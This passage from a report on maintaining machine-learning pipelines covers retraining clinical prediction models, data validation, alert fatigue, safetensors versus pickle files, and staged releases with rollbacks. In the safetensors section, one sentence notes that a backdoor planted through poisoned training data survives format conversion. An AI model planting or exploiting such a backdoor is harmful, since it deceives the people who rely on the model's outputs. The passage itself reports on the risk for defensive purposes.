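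The old model predicted too many injuries, so most of the department's 18 regions looked better than expected. With either updated version, 16 regions performed as expected and two were getting worse. A manager who relied on the old model could have missed the decline in those two.

A more recent comparison, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated different retraining schedules for a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed. Without retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. Calibration differed much more, with the frozen model's calibration error almost quadrupling while the retrained model's shrank. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly, so a hospital could get nearly all the benefit with about a quarter of the work.

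Clinical prediction models often need only small updates. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* reports that every updating method performed better than leaving the model unchanged, and that full refitting never did better than recalibration. In *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) likewise got better calibration from occasional updates, mostly recalibrations, than from refitting every year. In *Implementation of a dynamic model*, Tanner et al. (2024) report a ten-year test of a cystic fibrosis survival model in which updating helped whether the team tried it whenever new data arrived or waited for performance to decline.

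Because the versions differed only in maintenance, these comparisons are strong evidence that postponing updates makes predictions worse. But the researchers used stored records, so they did not measure whether better predictions would have changed anyone's treatment.

### Checks on incoming data

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input data can cancel out any gains from better training. The paper describes Google's method, which checks each record against a schema, a list of the types and ranges that each feature should have. A schema for the imagined hospital might require creatinine to be a positive number, but that rule would not have caught the new analyser, because 5.0 is also positive.

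Amazon's researchers built Deequ to reduce the work of writing such rules. The tool, described in *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, examines a data set, suggests rules and sets thresholds from past measurements. Someone still has to review the suggestions, because a tool that learns from faulty data may treat the fault as normal. A suitable reviewer may be hard to find. *Automated data validation in machine learning systems*, also from Amazon, notes that different experts or teams usually hold parts of the necessary knowledge, as in the hospital, where a laboratory technician knows the units and a programmer knows the script.

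Another method compares each day's data with the recent past. If Q is a daily statistic, such as a feature's average, the check accepts a new value within

average of Q over the last 7 days ± z × standard deviation of Q over those days.

Suppose the hospital's average creatinine has been about 100 micromoles per litre, with a standard deviation of 2. With z = 3, the check accepts averages from 94 to 106. The new analyser would lower the average to about 1.1, so the team would get an alert on the first day.

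This works less well with many features. If each of 20,000 features has a 0.27% chance of leaving its range on a normal day, engineers will get about 54 false alarms a day. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system at Meta that alerted engineers when the share of non-missing values in a feature dropped by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method.

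Meta also had schema checks and hand-written rules like those from Google and Amazon, but they did not catch its failures precisely enough. The rules themselves became configuration debt, because engineers had to maintain them for features other people had created, which became harder as the data changed and staff left.

The team's method, GATE, groups features that usually change together and raises an alarm only if a whole group looks unusual. The researchers tested it on about a month of data from each of two Instagram pipelines and compared it with an earlier method, setting both to catch 90% of failures. The share of alarms that were genuine was 2.9 times as high with the best version of GATE on one pipeline and 1.3 times as high on the other.

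The first pipeline had only about 5 to 10 bad days in the month, depending on the definition of failure, so the 2.9 figure is uncertain. The experiment also compared alarms with other alarms, so it shows that better checks can find bad data, but it doesn't show how many faulty models those checks kept out of use.

### Monitoring and false alarms

Clinical monitoring usually checks a model's predictions as well as its inputs. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a system that compares predictions with patients' outcomes as they become known. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020), written by the system's developers, explains that the system continually adjusts a curve of predicted against actual risk and looks for a rise in recent errors. Its alerts also identify a window of recent records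 that a team could use to update the model. The system can't detect a decline until the outcomes are known.

False alarms are a problem outside Meta too. They were the most common complaint among the machine learning engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). One engineer said colleagues dreaded being on call because of them. Teams responded by silencing alerts, which could hide a real failure.

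In an example with invented numbers, a monthly check costs $500, and the pipeline has a 2% chance each month of developing a fault that costs $8,000 a month while it lasts. Without the check, someone notices the fault after ten months, whereas with it the fault lasts half a month on average.

| Expected monthly cost | No check | Monthly check | Check with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected faults | $1,600 | $80 | $80 |
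| Running the check | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Investigating false alarms | $0 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Total | $1,600 | $580 | $2,080 |

The check saves $1,020 a month if it never gives a false alarm. In the last column, it gives one every two months, and each takes $3,000 of staff time to investigate, so the check costs more than it saves. A film recommender's owners might reasonably drop it. A hospital might keep it, because the $8,000 doesn't include any injury to a patient. Running the check but ignoring its alarms is the worst choice, because it costs $500 a month and prevents nothing.

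### Model files that cannot run code

A pickle file can run code when someone opens it. The safetensors format, first released in September 2022, holds only a model's numbers and a short description of how they are arranged. It contains no instructions for Python to carry out, so switching formats removes that way of attacking a pipeline. It is less clear how many people have switched.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 22,834 model files in 4,023 repositories, or project folders, on Hugging Face. Unsafe formats, which can carry malicious code, accounted for 59% of the files, but this figure doesn't measure how many files contained such code.

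A year later, *PickleBall* (2025) reported that pickle models were still common and that their monthly downloads were rising. Repositories that offered a model in both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month. Owners often keep the pickle file after converting a model so that older programs still work. The download figure does not show which file people opened, but as long as the pickle file remains, a program can load it by mistake. One of SGLang's flaws came from a similar decision to keep old files working.

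*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) advises developers to check that a model still performs properly after conversion. A safe format does not protect against poisoned training data, because a backdoor is in the model's weights and survives the conversion.

### Inventories and named accounts

A component inventory lists the packages, data sources and model files each pipeline uses, with their versions. When someone announces a security flaw, the team can search the list instead of inspecting every machine. After the attack on the Trivy scanner, for example, a company with an up-to-date inventory could have quickly found which pipelines had run the malicious version.

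A package inventory would have helped less with the copied code behind ShadowMQ, because it would not list copied lines. The inventory also needs regular updates, because a team relying on a year-old list may wrongly conclude that it does not use a dangerous package.

Access controls can reveal undeclared consumers. In the imagined hospital, anyone could read the file of risk scores. If the hospital required every program to use its own named account, the access log would show the staffing program reading the file every night, and the model's owners could warn the analyst before changing anything. The hospital would be wise to record who reads the file for a few weeks before blocking anyone, because the wards depend on the staffing program for their night roster. The log would still miss people who get the scores second-hand, for instance from a spreadsheet the analyst e-mails to a colleague.

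The argument for both remedies is based on how they work, which is weaker evidence than the comparisons of clinical models. To test named accounts directly, researchers could introduce them for some pipelines and not for others, then count how often a change to a model unexpectedly disrupted another program. Tukur and colleagues list 34 guidelines, 8 for safety and 26 for security, but do not test them.

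### When the repair does the damage

Many of the failures in cars and finance began with a change to a system that had been working. Tesla's false braking, Waymo's school bus violations and Equifax's wrong credit scores all followed software updates. Constant repair means more changes, and each one can introduce a fault.

Updates can do harm even without a programming mistake. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated patients whose risk stayed constant over time, and updated models ended up less well calibrated than one that was never updated. When the risk changed, the model without updates got steadily worse. Updating therefore helps when the model needs correction, but otherwise it can fit the model to chance variation.

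The amount of data matters for the same reason. Suppose 5% of patients die and a hospital recalibrates its model using the last 200. The expected number of deaths is 10, but chance typically shifts the count by about 3, so the new estimate could easily be 30% too high or too low. With 2,000 patients, the typical error is about 10%. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* settled on the most recent 2,000 patients for its COVID-19 models. Using more patients would have made the estimates steadier but slower to respond to each new wave.

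*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for choosing the smallest sufficient repair. In simulations, the test generally recommended no update when nothing had changed, intercept correction when the outcome became more or less common, and refitting when the relation between inputs and outcome changed. On real hospital records, however, it sometimes selected too simple a repair because there were too few recent patients.

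An update can also improve one measure of a model's performance and worsen another. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three models through 1.74 million operations on American veterans. The system updated a model whenever its calibration slipped. The updates corrected calibration, but the model that predicted hospital readmission ended with lower sensitivity than it had at the start, so it missed a larger share of the patients who were readmitted.

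A likely reason is that readmissions became rarer, falling from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Correcting the model lowers the predicted risks, so fewer patients exceed the alert threshold if it stays the same. Sculley and colleagues warned about such fixed thresholds in 2015. Updating the pneumonia model also improved calibration more for men than for women, probably because men had about ten times as many operations in the data. In other cases, updating narrowed the gap between the sexes.

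Retraining can also prolong the effects of a temporary fault. In an example from Shankar and colleagues, a new version of the Facebook app has no working sound, and the model that ranks posts retrains on the faulty records. When engineers repair the sound, the model is wrong again because it has adapted to the fault. The usual test before release may not catch this, since the test records come from the same faulty data. At Meta, the system often retrains before engineers have fixed a bug. If engineers block every suspicious update, however, the old model goes stale.

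A model can also learn wrong patterns when it is retrained on clean data. In a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, doctors' successful treatments made high-risk patients look safe.

### Releasing changes gradually

A staged release limits the damage from a bad update. The team gives the new version to a small share of users, compares its results with the old version's, and expands the release only if nothing has gone wrong. Tesla sent its faulty 2021 update to customers who had agreed to test early software, so it reached fewer than 12,000 cars.

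A small trial can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of triggering it. For a 95% chance, the trial would need about 30,000 requests. Waymo's first known school bus violation, for example, came only after the company had deployed the new software widely.

A hospital can instead run a new model and record its predictions without showing them to doctors until the patients' outcomes are known. This avoids exposing patients to an untested model. But if the outcomes take a year to appear, doctors will keep using the old model for that year, even if it has become dangerous.

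If a problem appears after release, the team can go back to the previous version, called a rollback. Anthropic ended one of its 2025 faults this way, eight days after the wrong setting went live. A rollback works only if the old version still fits the rest of the pipeline. Restoring last year's risk model won't help a hospital if the laboratory has changed its units since then. Knight Capital's rollback made its losses worse because the previous version contained the fault.

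When no version of a system is safe, the remaining option is to use it less. Waymo did this in 2026 when it stopped freeway trips while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends deciding in advance which results should trigger a warning and which should suspend a model. It also recommends having a rollback plan, having a named person approve each update, and looking for the cause of a decline in performance before retraining. These recommendations are expert advice rather than measured results.

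For medical devices, regulation can add another delay, because a manufacturer may need new approval for a changed model. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan. According to *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, the manufacturer specifies at the start which changes it intends to make and how it will make them. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the model still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test images.

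Such a plan removes one reason for leaving a stale model in use, but it covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw, and how well it protects patients depends on the tests it requires. *PRIME 2.0* recommends that teams repeat all the tests done before the original release whenever they change a model. If a plan had required only calibration tests, the readmission updates in the veterans' study could have passed, even though the updated model missed more patients.
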